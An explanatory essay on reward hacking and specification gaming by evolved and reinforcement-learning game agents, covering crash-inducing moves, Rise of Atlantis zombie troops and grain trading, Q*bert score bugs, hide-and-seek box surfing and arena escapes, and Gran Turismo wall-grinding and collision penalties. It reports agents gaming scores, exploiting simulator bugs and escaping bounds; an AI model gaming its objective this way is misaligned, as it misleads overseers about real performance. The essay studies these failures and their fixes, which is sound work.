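The simplest fix is a board with edges. WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts, ran a similar class tournament on a bounded board and provided a referee program that detected faulty moves. Gomocup's *Detail Information* specifies boards of 15 by 15 and 20 by 20 squares for its yearly five-in-a-row contest for programs, so a rival has at most 400 squares to store. It also makes moves outside the board illegal. If an illegal move loses the game, selection works against networks that choose squares far outside the board.

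An organiser who wants to keep the board unlimited could instead require every move to be within ten squares of an existing mark. Each move then adds at most ten rows and ten columns to the grid. After 100 moves, the grid is at most 991 by 991 squares, which fits in a megabyte.

The students who wrote the rival programs could also have replaced the grid with a list of occupied squares, in which a distant mark takes up no more memory than a near one. Miikkulainen evidently kept using unlimited boards, since UT Austin's *Homework 1* (2000) asks students to write a connect-four program for an infinite grid and to represent the board in a way that works on it. The trick would have been weaker in that game, because pieces drop and stack up, so a distant move makes the board wider but not taller. A grid 22,000 columns wide and four rows high has only 88,000 squares.

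A memory limit would not have helped, because a rival that needs more memory than it can get would still fail. Such a limit protects the organiser's computer. *Gomocup 2026 Announcement* (Sun, 2026) gives Gomocup's limit as 1 gigabyte per program.

### Changing what a crash is worth

The organiser can also disqualify unreliable programs, as Gomocup does with those that fail more than 10 per cent of the time. This removes the most fragile ones, but a program can pass ordinary tests and still crash when an opponent does something unusual.

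At RPI, a university in New York State, an instructor ran a connect-four tournament with 46 entries and 2,070 games. Many of the students' programs had bugs, so the instructor changed the tournament software to pick a random valid move whenever a program produced an error, and the game went on. The same rule in Texas would have made the far-away move less valuable but probably still worth playing, because a rival that failed on every turn would play at random and be easy to beat.

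A more reliable rule for breeding is to give the network no points for any game that ends in a crash, whichever program failed. The far-away move then scores no better than a loss. The network also gets no points when a rival crashes for unrelated reasons, but this matters little if such crashes are rare. Counting a crash as a draw worth half a point would be worse, because a network that wins 30 per cent of its normal games and loses the rest would score more by crashing every rival.

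The tournament does not need the same rule. A forfeit is a reasonable penalty for a program that cannot handle a legal move, and the students entered their programs to win.

### Breeding players for Rise of Atlantis

The developers of Rise of Atlantis wanted their computer players to find faults. *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games* (Salge, Lipski and colleagues, 2008) describes this turn-based strategy game from the Technical University of Braunschweig. Players command heroes and troops in a pre-industrial world with some fantasy elements. They explore, gather resources, win over villages and fight.

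The team had no formula for good play, so they used coevolution. The algorithm started with 128 random genomes, matched them at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 were left after 96 matches. It then refilled the population by crossing random pairs of survivors, changing about one gene in each child, and started the matches again. The team stopped the process after about 24 hours of computing.

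The computer players took 300 turns on average to finish a game. The team estimated that a person would need two minutes per turn, or ten hours per game. After twenty generations, the computer players were significantly better than the random ones they started from. Those generations involved 1,920 matches, which would take people about 19,000 hours to play at that rate.

Each genome supplied the settings for a decision program written by hand, because a genome could not list a response to every position when the map alone has trillions of variations. Three groups of six or seven undergraduates wrote the programs, and each group spent three months on a different kind.

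In the Swarm AI, every hero or troop decided for itself. Each unit was driven by hunger, loneliness, curiosity, fear and anger, and its genome set how strongly each of these pushed it toward each action. There was no overall plan, but aversion to loneliness made units move in clusters, which worked well in war and in managing resources.

The Councillor AI had separate councillors for war, infrastructure, expansion and gathering resources. Each had a list of requests, such as a workshop or more soldiers, and the genome influenced which came first. It could save up for expensive buildings but coped badly with attacks and sudden changes. The Reactive AI looked for situations such as enemies on the border or a shortage of resources, and the genome weighted the possible responses. It dealt with attacks much better than the Councillor AI.

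The Swarm AI was the simplest, but to the team's surprise it found the most strategies and bugs. Salge and colleagues attribute this to its decisions taking less computing, which let it play more games and go through more generations in the same time. It was also easier to update when the rules changed, which happened often because the game was still in development.

The number of decisions written by hand may also have mattered. Many of the Councillor AI's crucial decisions were fixed in its code, where the genetic algorithm could not change them. If a program always feeds its heroes, for instance, the algorithm cannot test what happens when a hero starves. In Rise of Atlantis, a starving hero could crash the game.

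### The troop of minus one

The game stores each troop's size as a whole number. When a member dies, the game subtracts one, and if the number reaches zero, it erases the troop.

A hero can hire a troop in a settlement, and the number of people hired depends on the hero's efficiency. A hero who goes without food for a long time comes close to death and becomes much less efficient. If a healthy hero would hire ten people, a starving one at 4 per cent efficiency would hire 0.4. If the game rounds this down, it creates a troop of zero people.

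The game did not erase this troop because it checked for a count of exactly zero, and only after a death. The next death took the count from 0 to −1, so the troop stayed in the game and could no longer die.

Salge and colleagues call these troops "zombie units" and report that they produced food and gold every turn. Upkeep probably explains this. Each person in a troop uses one unit of food and one piece of gold per turn, so a troop of −1 people adds one of each to the player's stock. The game crashed when it tried to simulate a battle with such a troop, but Salge and colleagues do not say which part of the battle calculation failed.

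Crashing the game helped a genome survive because the algorithm deleted losers, and a crashed match had no loser. Suppose the algorithm keeps both players after a crash, and a genome has to get through two matches to be among the 32 survivors. If it loses 60 per cent of normal matches, its chance of surviving is 0.4², or 16 per cent. If it can crash half of the matches it would have lost, it loses only 30 per cent, and its chance rises to 0.7², or 49 per cent. The network in Texas needed its own program to keep running while its rival's failed, but in Rise of Atlantis a player could benefit from a crash that ended the match for both sides.

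If every genome evolved to crash every match, the population would never shrink to 32 and breeding would stall, which the developers would notice quickly. They would have more trouble spotting a player that crashed only some of its games.

The computer players used only legal orders, the same ones available to human players. They also connected to the game's server in the same way and received only the information a person would have had, so they couldn't see hidden parts of the map. Any human player could have starved a hero and then sent him to recruit. Salge and colleagues think ordinary testers would have had trouble finding the bug, because it combines several things that people instinctively avoid. Several computer players developed ways to crash the game, but the team describes only this one in detail.

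They do not describe the fix. The game could block the creation of any troop with fewer than one person, or delete any troop whose count is zero or less. Either small change would stop this crash, but not the others.

Checks for impossible numbers would also have helped Robert Feldt, who in 1997 bred control programs for the brakes that stop aircraft after they land on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues report that some programs produced a force too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave the landing a perfect score.

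Changing the selection rule would cover crashes that nobody has found yet. If the algorithm deleted both players after a crash, a losing player could no longer save itself by crashing the game. Some good players would be deleted because their opponent caused a crash, but that is probably acceptable for a studio breeding opponents for a finished game. The Braunschweig team were looking for bugs, so the original rule was useful to them because it bred players that were good at finding crashes.

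### Grain and the price floor

One computer player found a way to grow without limit while the game ran normally. It hired as many troops as possible and sent them all to harvest grain, which was freely available and grew back. The troops ate some of the grain and sold the rest at the nearest settlement, and the player spent the money on more troops.

This was profitable because the price of grain could only halve, however much the player sold. Its regular price was two gold pieces, and the game did not let any price fall below one. Prices in a settlement otherwise depended on supply and demand, so the price should have collapsed when the player sold far more grain than the villagers could ever have used.

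Salge and colleagues do not give the size of a harvest, but an example shows why the limit mattered. Suppose that each turn, each person harvests four units of grain, eats one, sells three and is paid one gold piece.

| Price of grain | Income from three units | Profit after pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gold | 6 gold | 5 gold |
| 1 gold (the old minimum) | 3 gold | 2 gold |
| 0.25 gold | 0.75 gold | −0.25 gold |

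At the old minimum price, each harvester still earns two gold pieces per turn. If hiring a harvester costs ten gold pieces, the player can increase their number by a fifth every turn, so ten harvesters become about 380 after twenty turns. Once the price can fall below a third of a gold piece, every extra harvester loses money and the growth stops.

The team changed the minimum price, and the strategy disappeared. They didn't need to change anything else because the rest of the price system worked as intended. The minimum applied to all goods, so the change should have prevented the same trick with any other cheap product.

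Salge and colleagues think an experienced player could also have found the grain strategy. That player would have had to repeat the same dull orders for more and more troops, or risk losing to someone who did. They call this a dominant strategy, one that always beats the alternatives, and they removed it because it would have made the game less fun.

Changing the rules can also make an option worthless. When the designers added costs and requirements to iron production, most of the computer players stopped making anything that depended on iron. They also stopped training horses once this required a stable. The designers therefore had to breed the players again after a change to see how it affected the rest of the game.

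### A strategy the designers kept

In a later run, many computer players began by hiring more troops than they could support for long. The extra troops gathered resources and provided protection early on. The designers had not planned this, but they left it in the game.

Their reasons were that players did not need the strategy to win and that it looked like fun, since it gave people more to do during the game's slow start. The existing rules also limited it, because troops become unhappy without pay and unhealthy without food, so the player had to judge how many people to hire and how long to keep them. The grain strategy required no such judgment because more harvesters were always better.

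Early over-hiring surprised the designers as much as the grain trade did, and it also helped players win. The two strategies differed in how they affected the other choices in the game, which a genetic algorithm does not measure. The algorithm can show that many winning players hire early, but a designer has to decide whether people would enjoy doing the same. Salge and colleagues report that tests with human players before and after the changes showed that the game had become more fun. They give no figures and do not report a separate test of the strategy they kept.

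## Evolved players of Q*bert and the limits of patching a finished game

The developers of Rise of Atlantis could change their game when a computer player found a fault in it, but researchers who breed players for an old commercial game have less freedom to do so. For *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter bred neural networks at the University of Freiburg to play eight Atari games. Some of their networks for Q*bert, which came out in 1983, scored points by exploiting bugs in the game.

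In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. When every cube has the target colour, the round ends and the next begins. A snake called Coily chases the player, and a player who jumps off the pyramid normally loses a life.

### An evolution strategy

The Freiburg team used an evolution strategy, which keeps a single genome instead of crossing pairs of parents from a varied population. It makes every child by adding small random numbers to all of the genome's weights, then blends the random changes of the best children into one new parent.

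Each generation had 798 children, and each child played one game. The algorithm updated the parent with a blend of the best 50 children's changes, weighted by rank. The best child's changes made up about 8 per cent of the blend, the tenth's about 3 per cent and the fiftieth's almost nothing. The best child got the same 8 per cent whether it scored a million points or came first by a single point. One exploiting driver could quickly have taken over the population at Essex, but here one lucky child moved the parent only slightly, so an exploit could take hold only if later children kept finding it.

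The network had about 1.7 million weights. It received four recent screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chose the joystick command with the highest output. Its fitness was its total game score across all lives. A game could last up to 25,000 steps, or nearly half an hour if each step covers four frames. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours.

Researchers at OpenAI had shown in 2017 that a more specialised evolution strategy could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. The Freiburg team wanted to know whether a simple one from the 1970s would do as well. They trained three networks per game with each method, tested every network in 30 games, and compared best with best, second with second and third with third. The simple strategy did significantly better in 9 of the 24 comparisons and worse in 7, while 8 showed no clear difference.

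These are the average scores for Q*bert:

| Training run | Simple strategy | OpenAI's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Second | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Third | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The average score of 263,242 combines two very different kinds of game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. According to the notes accompanying their code, which liorfuks reproduces in *meta_pop*, the bug appeared in the other eight. The average and its spread are consistent with scores of roughly 970,000 in those eight games and a few thousand in the rest.

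The method did not work well in every game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

### Luring the snake off the edge

In the first exploit, the player stops trying to finish the round. It waits until Coily is next to it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the player collects the points, and the cycle repeats.

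In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one. They corrected this in the final version, where they call the trick a known bug and say that the game does not count the jump as a lost life. The scoring rules in a contest thread by Ze_ro (2006), *HSC Season 4 Week 3 Qbert*, also contradict the first explanation, because under them players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. *Specification Gaming Examples* still lists the extra life as the reason the trick works.

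According to the contest's figures, killing Coily this way earns 500 points and completing a round earns a bonus of 3,100. Seven kills are therefore worth more than the bonus, and the player can keep killing Coily without facing a harder round.

Human players had known a very similar trick for years. During the 2006 contest, one asked whether to ban the "top-jumping bug", since anyone could use it to reach any score without clearing the first pyramid. Ze_ro ruled it off-limits. Atari Compendium, a catalogue of Atari games and their bugs, describes the human version as a jump right from the top cube, whereas the Freiburg network jumped left from the cube just below. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say how many training runs produced the trick.

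### The round that did not end

The second exploit produced the scores near a million. The player completes the first round in a particular sequence of jumps, but the game does not move on to the second round. The cubes blink, the player hops apparently at random, and the score climbs quickly. Only one of the three training runs in the table has an average high enough to involve this bug.

BBC News' _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ reported that the researchers had used an "updated version" of the game, which left some players wondering which version they had tested. The researchers used the Atari 2600 home console version, running in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, told the BBC that he did not know the home version's code and did not expect the arcade game to behave this way.

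Within weeks, a player reproduced the bug on a real console, as he reported in a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened as *Qbert infinite points*. Some players had suspected the emulator, which would have made the bug a flaw in the researchers' software, like the collision bugs in Sims's simulator. To trigger the bug, the player had to pause for a split second after the round ended and then move. Atari Compendium adds that without the pause, a red Coily appears and the game continues to the next round as usual.

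Chrabaszcz and colleagues call the bug previously unknown. Another player in the same thread remembered triggering it repeatedly by tugging the joystick while the game added up the end-of-round bonus. He had usually jumped off the pyramid and died before he could exploit it, and he did not recall noticing the extra points. His account came after the news reports, so it is weaker evidence than the 2006 thread. If he was right, players had already triggered the bug but had not learned to exploit it.

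Nobody has confirmed the cause. In 2020 the poster ChildOfCv offered a theory in *AI beats Qbert in all new way*, a thread started by LS650 (2018). The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a list with one entry per row, and the countdown for the end-of-round bonus comes directly after the list. Coily sometimes moves two squares instead of one. If he does this near the bottom of the pyramid as the round ends, he lands in a nonexistent seventh row. The game then repeatedly writes his position over the countdown, so the countdown never reaches zero and the round never ends. This would also explain why Coily disappears from the screen but keeps making noise. ChildOfCv had not yet checked the theory by watching the console's memory.

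### Why the game stayed as it was

The Freiburg team could not look up the fault in the code. *HackAtari* (2024), a project that produces altered versions of Atari games, notes that the standard research environments come without source code. Even with the code, fixing the game would have defeated much of the purpose of using it, because researchers test their methods on the same Atari games to compare scores. A network trained on a corrected game could not fairly be compared with one trained on the original.

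Altering the games has since become easier. *HackAtari* overwrites selected memory cells while a game is running. *JAXtari* (2026) offers ready-made changes, such as removing the enemies or the damage from falls in the platform game Montezuma's Revenge. If ChildOfCv's theory is right, a program could restore the countdown whenever Coily's position overwrote it. Comparing scores would still be a problem, because other researchers would have to adopt the same change.

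Researchers have been more willing to repair the software around a game. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes such a repair for Montezuma's Revenge, where the score counter rolls over after a million points. The research environment treated the rollover as a loss of a million points, so the researchers changed how it measured the score, without changing the moves available to the player. In Q*bert's blinking pyramid bug, by contrast, the environment correctly passes on points that the game itself awards.

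### Limits on time and lives

The Freiburg networks already played under a time limit, which keeps an endless exploit from producing an unlimited score. But the blinking pyramid yields about 39 points per step (970,000 points in 25,000 steps), so it would overtake the second-best run's average of 16,673 points after about 430 steps, or half a minute of play. A limit short enough to make the exploit worthless would also stop a good player from getting far.

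In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argue against any limit on the length of a game. In some games every good player reaches the limit with almost the same score, and human records often take several hours. They propose ending a game only after five minutes without any reward. This rule would end games that freeze, but it would not stop either of the Freiburg exploits, because both keep earning points.

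Ending the game at the first lost life would not stop the cliff trick either, because the game doesn't register the jump as a death.

Toromanoff and colleagues also make the environment repeat the player's previous command a quarter of the time, which disrupts memorised sequences and makes the exploit harder to learn. If the blinking pyramid depended on ten moments at which a repeated command would spoil it, it would work in 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, of games. At 970,000 points each time, that would still add more than 50,000 to the average, three times what the second-best run scored.

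### Counting rounds instead of points

Researchers can change the fitness function instead of the game. If they count completed rounds, the cliff trick scores nothing and the blinking pyramid scores one round at most. Early in training, however, nearly every network fails to finish the first round and scores zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing which ones to breed. Yosh avoided the same problem in Trackmania by scoring distance first and switching to checkpoint times later. In Q*bert, researchers could give partial credit for the largest number of cubes that showed the target colour at once.

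Developers have to write a score of this kind separately for each game. That works for someone who wants a good opponent for one game, but the Freiburg team were testing a general method on eight games, and using each game's built-in score let them treat all eight alike.

### Separating the exploit from the score

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a search method that ran into a bug in Montezuma's Revenge called the "treasure room curse", which lets the player stay in a room where valuable gems keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring path used the bug. The researchers excluded those paths before choosing the ones they would train a player on.

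*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further by removing the exploit during the search. The bug in the game gives points when the player jumps from a rope and touches a certain platform while carrying a key. Whenever the player receives a reward, the program compares a small area of the screen with stored pictures of the room and checks for sudden movement beside the rope. If both match, it marks that copy of the player as dead and replaces it with a copy of a better one. The researchers had to find the bug before they could write the test, so the method doesn't protect against bugs they haven't found. They also had to decide what counted as a bug. They let their players wait for a key in the first room to reappear, because some levels require it several times.

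A similar program for Q*bert could look for the blinking cubes. If it ran only after training, the researchers could report the eight exploit games separately from the 22 ordinary ones, which would be far more informative than an average of 263,242. But the evolution strategy would already have bred the network for the exploit, and it might play ordinary games worse than a network that had never been rewarded for the exploit.

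Such a count would also help with later results. *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a reinforcement-learning system, lists an average score of about 580,000 for the same game. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether it came from long, skilful play or from a bug.

### Whether using a bug is cheating

The remaining choice is to accept the million points as legal play. Press coverage split on this. MIT Technology Review ran the headline *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating*, while eTeknix wrote that the AI "isn't cheating, it's exploiting the code".

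The case for accepting the result is that the network did what its makers asked. It used only joystick commands, its fitness was the game score, and nobody had given it a rule against exploiting bugs. A person with the original console can do the same. Chrabaszcz and colleagues rightly present the exploits as evidence that their simple method can find unusual solutions.

Human competitors usually have rules about exploits. According to Old School Gamer Magazine, the default category at Twin Galaxies, which keeps video game records, forbids both glitches and "leeching", or milking a game for points instead of progressing. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* allows leeching but not glitches. The cliff trick would be illegal under both sets of rules. Toromanoff and colleagues found a player of Bank Heist that collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. If no bug was involved,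 that would be illegal only at Twin Galaxies.

Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, sometimes create a separate category for runs that use a bug. In 2018 a player called ersatz_cats used a glitch to finish the Atari game Barnstorming in 29.97 seconds, compared with a record of 32.72 seconds without it. Kotaku Australia reported that this created a new category. In *New developments on Barnstorming on Atari 2600* (2018), the player credits others with finding the exploit.

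People who ban bugs can still disagree about which ones the ban should cover. In the 2006 contest, the player who had asked about top-jumping also mentioned a bug that sometimes saves a life when Coily catches Q*bert at the edge. He thought it might be fair, because it happens by accident and nobody can use it to pile up points. A genetic algorithm or evolution strategy removes the distinction between accidental and deliberate use, since it will select networks that repeat a lucky accident if the accident raises the score.

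Whether the Freiburg score counts as cheating therefore depends on what it is compared with. It is a valid result against other programs that face the same game and scoring, but not against human records set without glitches. It would not have beaten the top human score anyway, since the 2006 contest thread lists a top Twin Galaxies score of 2,161,000, more than twice what the network earned from the blinking pyramid.

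## The same exploits under reinforcement learning: hide-and-seek and Gran Turismo

OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek players, and Sony its Gran Turismo drivers, with reinforcement learning rather than a genetic algorithm. These agents still exploited faulty physics to move, escaped from the playing area and used walls to get round bends, much as bred opponents had done. A strong search can evidently find the gaps in an imperfect score without a genetic algorithm.

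### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena. The arena has three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that change from game to game. An agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object or lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

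A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and neither team earns any reward. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Neither team earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents learned by playing against copies of themselves, so their opponents improved along with them, as in coevolution. At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to climb in over a ramp. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their shelter.

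Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to "surf". A seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp to get onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter. The hiders had locked the ramps to make them useless, but the seekers could still climb them.

Surfing is possible because the simulator, as a shortcut, applies an agent's push directly to its body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. An agent that holds the box it is standing on therefore moves the box too. A person standing on a box cannot do this, because pushing their body forwards also pushes the box backwards with equal force. The simulator leaves out this opposing force, so the agent can move in a way that real physics would not allow, as Sims's creatures did through errors in his simulator.

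Surfing could greatly increase a seeker's reward. A seeker that never sees a hider during the 144 steps after the preparation phase ends the game with −144. If it surfs into the shelter after 60 of those steps and keeps a hider in view, it ends with −60 + 84, or +24.

Baker and colleagues do not report changing the physics to stop surfing. The hiders learned on their own to defend against it by locking every box before building the shelter. This worked only partly, as their average reward continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three 36 per cent more. A developer could have stopped surfing directly by letting agents push themselves only when they stand on something fixed.

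### Ramps over the wall and hiders on the run

*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes three more exploits from OpenAI's list, each in one sentence. In one of them, some seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which launched them upwards. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives no cause for the launch, but a simulator that pushes overlapping objects apart too hard could produce it, as with the falling part in Sims's simulator.

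Hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. This was a better defence than locking them, because seekers could not use a missing ramp to get onto a box. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking an object outside. They do not say whether the missing ramps prompted this rule, which would discourage the removals without fixing the physics.

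In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, using it as a shield. This worked because they were rewarded only for staying out of sight. Baker and colleagues stopped this with a reward of −10 for any agent that went too far outside a square 18 metres wide.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" does not specify whether an agent that leaves the arena loses the 10 points once or at every step. A single loss would not deter a hider that could stay out of sight for 100 steps by leaving, because it would score 200 points more than if it had been visible. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider that is out of sight beyond the arena gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step, which is worse than the −1 for being seen inside it.

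In a related game, agents got round such a penalty. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets in a walled arena and rewarded the seekers for eating them and the hiders for preventing it. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still frozen, then trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

In this game, hiders lost a point when they were too close to a wall after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, the trap appeared after half as much training. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the trap took twice as long to appear, but the hiders still found it by staying near the middle and using a long box to push the seekers away. Making frozen seekers immovable would have addressed the cause.

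### Why the search had to be so large

The seekers discovered surfing after about 380 million games, roughly 38,000 times the 10,000 trials in a hundred generations at Essex. When Baker and colleagues updated the network using a quarter as much experience or less each time, the agents never reached even the earlier stage of locking ramps. This supports Krakovna and colleagues' argument that a better algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

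Variation between games also helped the agents. With random walls and starting positions, all six stages appeared, including surfing and the defence against it. Only two appeared when Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the starting positions and the number of boxes. Varied games do not prevent surfing, because it works wherever there is a ramp and a loose box. At Essex, varying the start hindered the clock-driven cars, because they relied on hitting one wall at one angle.

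Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not foreseen surfing. They had no particular reason to test for it, since the movement rule works well for an agent on the floor. OpenAI comments that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, and Baker and colleagues call preventing such behaviour a problem for future research.

### Cars that ground along the wall

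Gran Turismo is a series of realistic racing games by Polyphony Digital, a Sony studio. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fuchs, Song and colleagues trained an agent to drive alone against the clock. They used four PlayStation 4 consoles with 20 cars on each. The game could not run faster than real time, and training took 56 to 73 hours.

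They wanted the shortest lap time, but a lap time arrives only once per lap and does not show which actions helped. So at each step they rewarded the car's progress along the track's centre line instead:

progress reward = distance along the centre line now − distance at the previous step

The agent learns to maximise future reward, but later reward counts for less. For one of the cars, each 0.1-second step multiplied the reward's weight by a discount factor of 0.982. A metre gained five seconds later therefore counted about 40 per cent (0.982⁵⁰) as much as a metre gained immediately.

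This makes braking look worse than it is. Suppose braking for a bend loses 30 metres of progress one second from now and gains 36 metres five seconds from now, because the car leaves the bend faster. Over the whole lap, braking gains 6 metres. After discounting, the loss counts as 25 metres and the gain as only 14.5.

Without a penalty for touching the walls, the agents took sharp bends without braking and ground along them. The same story is often told about racing drivers bred by genetic algorithms, but here the researchers themselves report the behavior, in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

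Fuchs and colleagues then tried a fixed penalty for touching the wall. The agent ignored a weak penalty, but a strong one made it brake fully and stand still to avoid any risk of contact.

### Why the penalty grows with speed

They solved the problem by making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed:

reward = progress − c × speed², while the car touches a wall

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Kinetic energy also grows with the square of speed, and Fuchs and colleagues justify the rule by how that energy affects a car that hits a wall in the game.

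The fixed penalty was too weak at high speed and too harsh at low speed. For example, a car at 50 metres per second earns 5 metres of progress in a tenth of a second, while a beginner at 5 metres per second earns half a metre. The table compares a fixed penalty of 1 point with a penalty of 0.002 × speed², where the 0.002 is chosen for illustration.

| Speed | Progress per step | Reward at the wall, fixed penalty | Reward at the wall, squared penalty |
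|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 20 m/s | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50 m/s | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 m/s | 6 | 5 | −1.2 |

A car that stands still earns 0. With the fixed penalty, a slow beginner earns more by stopping than by scraping the wall, while a fast car can grind along the wall and keep most of its reward. The squared penalty lets the beginner learn from its mistakes and takes away the fast car's entire reward. It also rewards a car that cannot avoid the wall for slowing down before it gets there.

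Fuchs and colleagues set c to 0.0005 but do not give the unit of speed. The unit matters here as much as it did for the Carvatar weights. If progress is in metres and speed in kilometres per hour, the penalty exceeds the progress reward above about 56 km/h. If speed is in metres per second, this happens only above 720 km/h, and below that speed the penalty only reduces the reward for progress along the wall.

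Either way, the agent learned to brake, slowing down from about 100 metres before the tightest hairpin. It beat the fastest human lap in all three combinations of car and track. In one of them, it finished in 1:15.913, ahead of the best of 52,303 players at 1:16.062. But when Fuchs and colleagues moved this agent to the hairpin track without further training, it got stuck in the bend.

Later Gran Turismo agents kept a wall penalty for the same reason. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the squared rule to stop an agent from saving time by hitting a wall. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) multiplies contact time by speed, rather than speed squared, to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. The Essex drivers had benefited from rebounding off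 walls in this way.

### The reward terms of GT Sophy

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, extended this work to races against other cars. Their agent, GT Sophy, received a weighted sum of several terms at every step, ten times a second. These are the main ones, before weighting, with speed in kilometres per hour:

| Term | Value at each step |
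|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off course |
| Leaving the course | −(seconds off course since the last step) × speed² |
| Wall contact | −(seconds touching a wall since the last step) × speed² |
| Any collision | −1 if the car touches another car |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² for each car it hits from behind |

The car counts as off course when at least three tyres are out of bounds. A penalty based only on time off course would favour faster cars, since they cross the grass sooner. On a 50-metre shortcut, a car at 100 km/h spends 1.8 seconds off course and one at 200 km/h spends 0.9, so the faster car's penalty would be half as large. Multiplying the time by speed makes the two penalties equal, and multiplying it by speed squared makes the faster car's penalty twice as large.

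The progress term also stops counting while the car is off course, so the agent has two reasons to stay on the track. With the full set of solo-driving terms, agents averaged 114.47 seconds a lap on the Maggiore track and kept 98 per cent of their laps within bounds. Without the off-course penalty, the average lap time rose to 115.07 seconds and the share of laps within bounds fell to 90 per cent.

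Squaring the speed would have made the off-course penalty enormous on the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h and corners are easy to cut. Wurman and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty there by the unsquared speed, and doubled it in the two hardest sections. Very large penalties can also make training unstable, so they limited how far any one adjustment could change the network that predicts future reward.

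Rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to win. It would follow a fast enough rival and collect its reward without risking a collision. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. Without the penalty, an agent could collect reward indefinitely by repeatedly dropping back ten metres and catching up again. The penalty makes each such cycle total zero (−10 + 10).

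Two researchers made a similar omission when they trained a bicycle in 1998. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, they rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to circle the goal.

### How the collision penalty made the agent too polite

Wall contact is easy to judge, but racing cars sometimes touch without either driver being at fault. Human referees, called stewards, decide who is to blame. GT Sophy received a signal from the game when it touched another car, but the signal didn't show who was at fault.

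In early tests, the agent lost reward for every collision, including those a rival caused. It sometimes braked near other cars or gave way to them. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that when the team made the collision penalties very large to show this effect more clearly, the agent pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

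That was a sensible response to the score. Suppose racing near other cars earns 30 points more than pulling over, before any collision penalty. If a driver collides in one encounter out of ten, racing scores better on average as long as the penalty is below 300 points. If a beginner collides in half of its encounters, pulling over scores better once the penalty exceeds 60. So a penalty that suits a skilled driver can keep a beginner from ever becoming skilled.

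The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They did not have enough labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit a rival without a penalty. Sony AI does not describe the individual loopholes, but a rule that always blames the car behind, for example, would let an agent swerve in front of a rival and brake.

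About a week before the first public race, test drivers at Polyphony Digital found that the agents pushed them out of the way and blocked too aggressively. The drivers said this would get the agents thrown out of the event.

The team then combined both approaches. A small penalty for every collision closed the loopholes, and a larger one for rear-end collisions discouraged clear misconduct without making the agent avoid all contact. For Sarthe, they added a further penalty for other collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a rival on a straight.

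Penalising every collision had made the agent timid in the first tests, but the later, smaller penalty, which also applied to every collision, did not. Sony AI attributes this to better driving skills and better training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's standard computer drivers caused many collisions when they raced GT Sophy. Agents that trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and raced poorly. The same reward terms can therefore produce a reckless or a timid driver, depending on the opponents it trains against.

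### A defeat and a rematch

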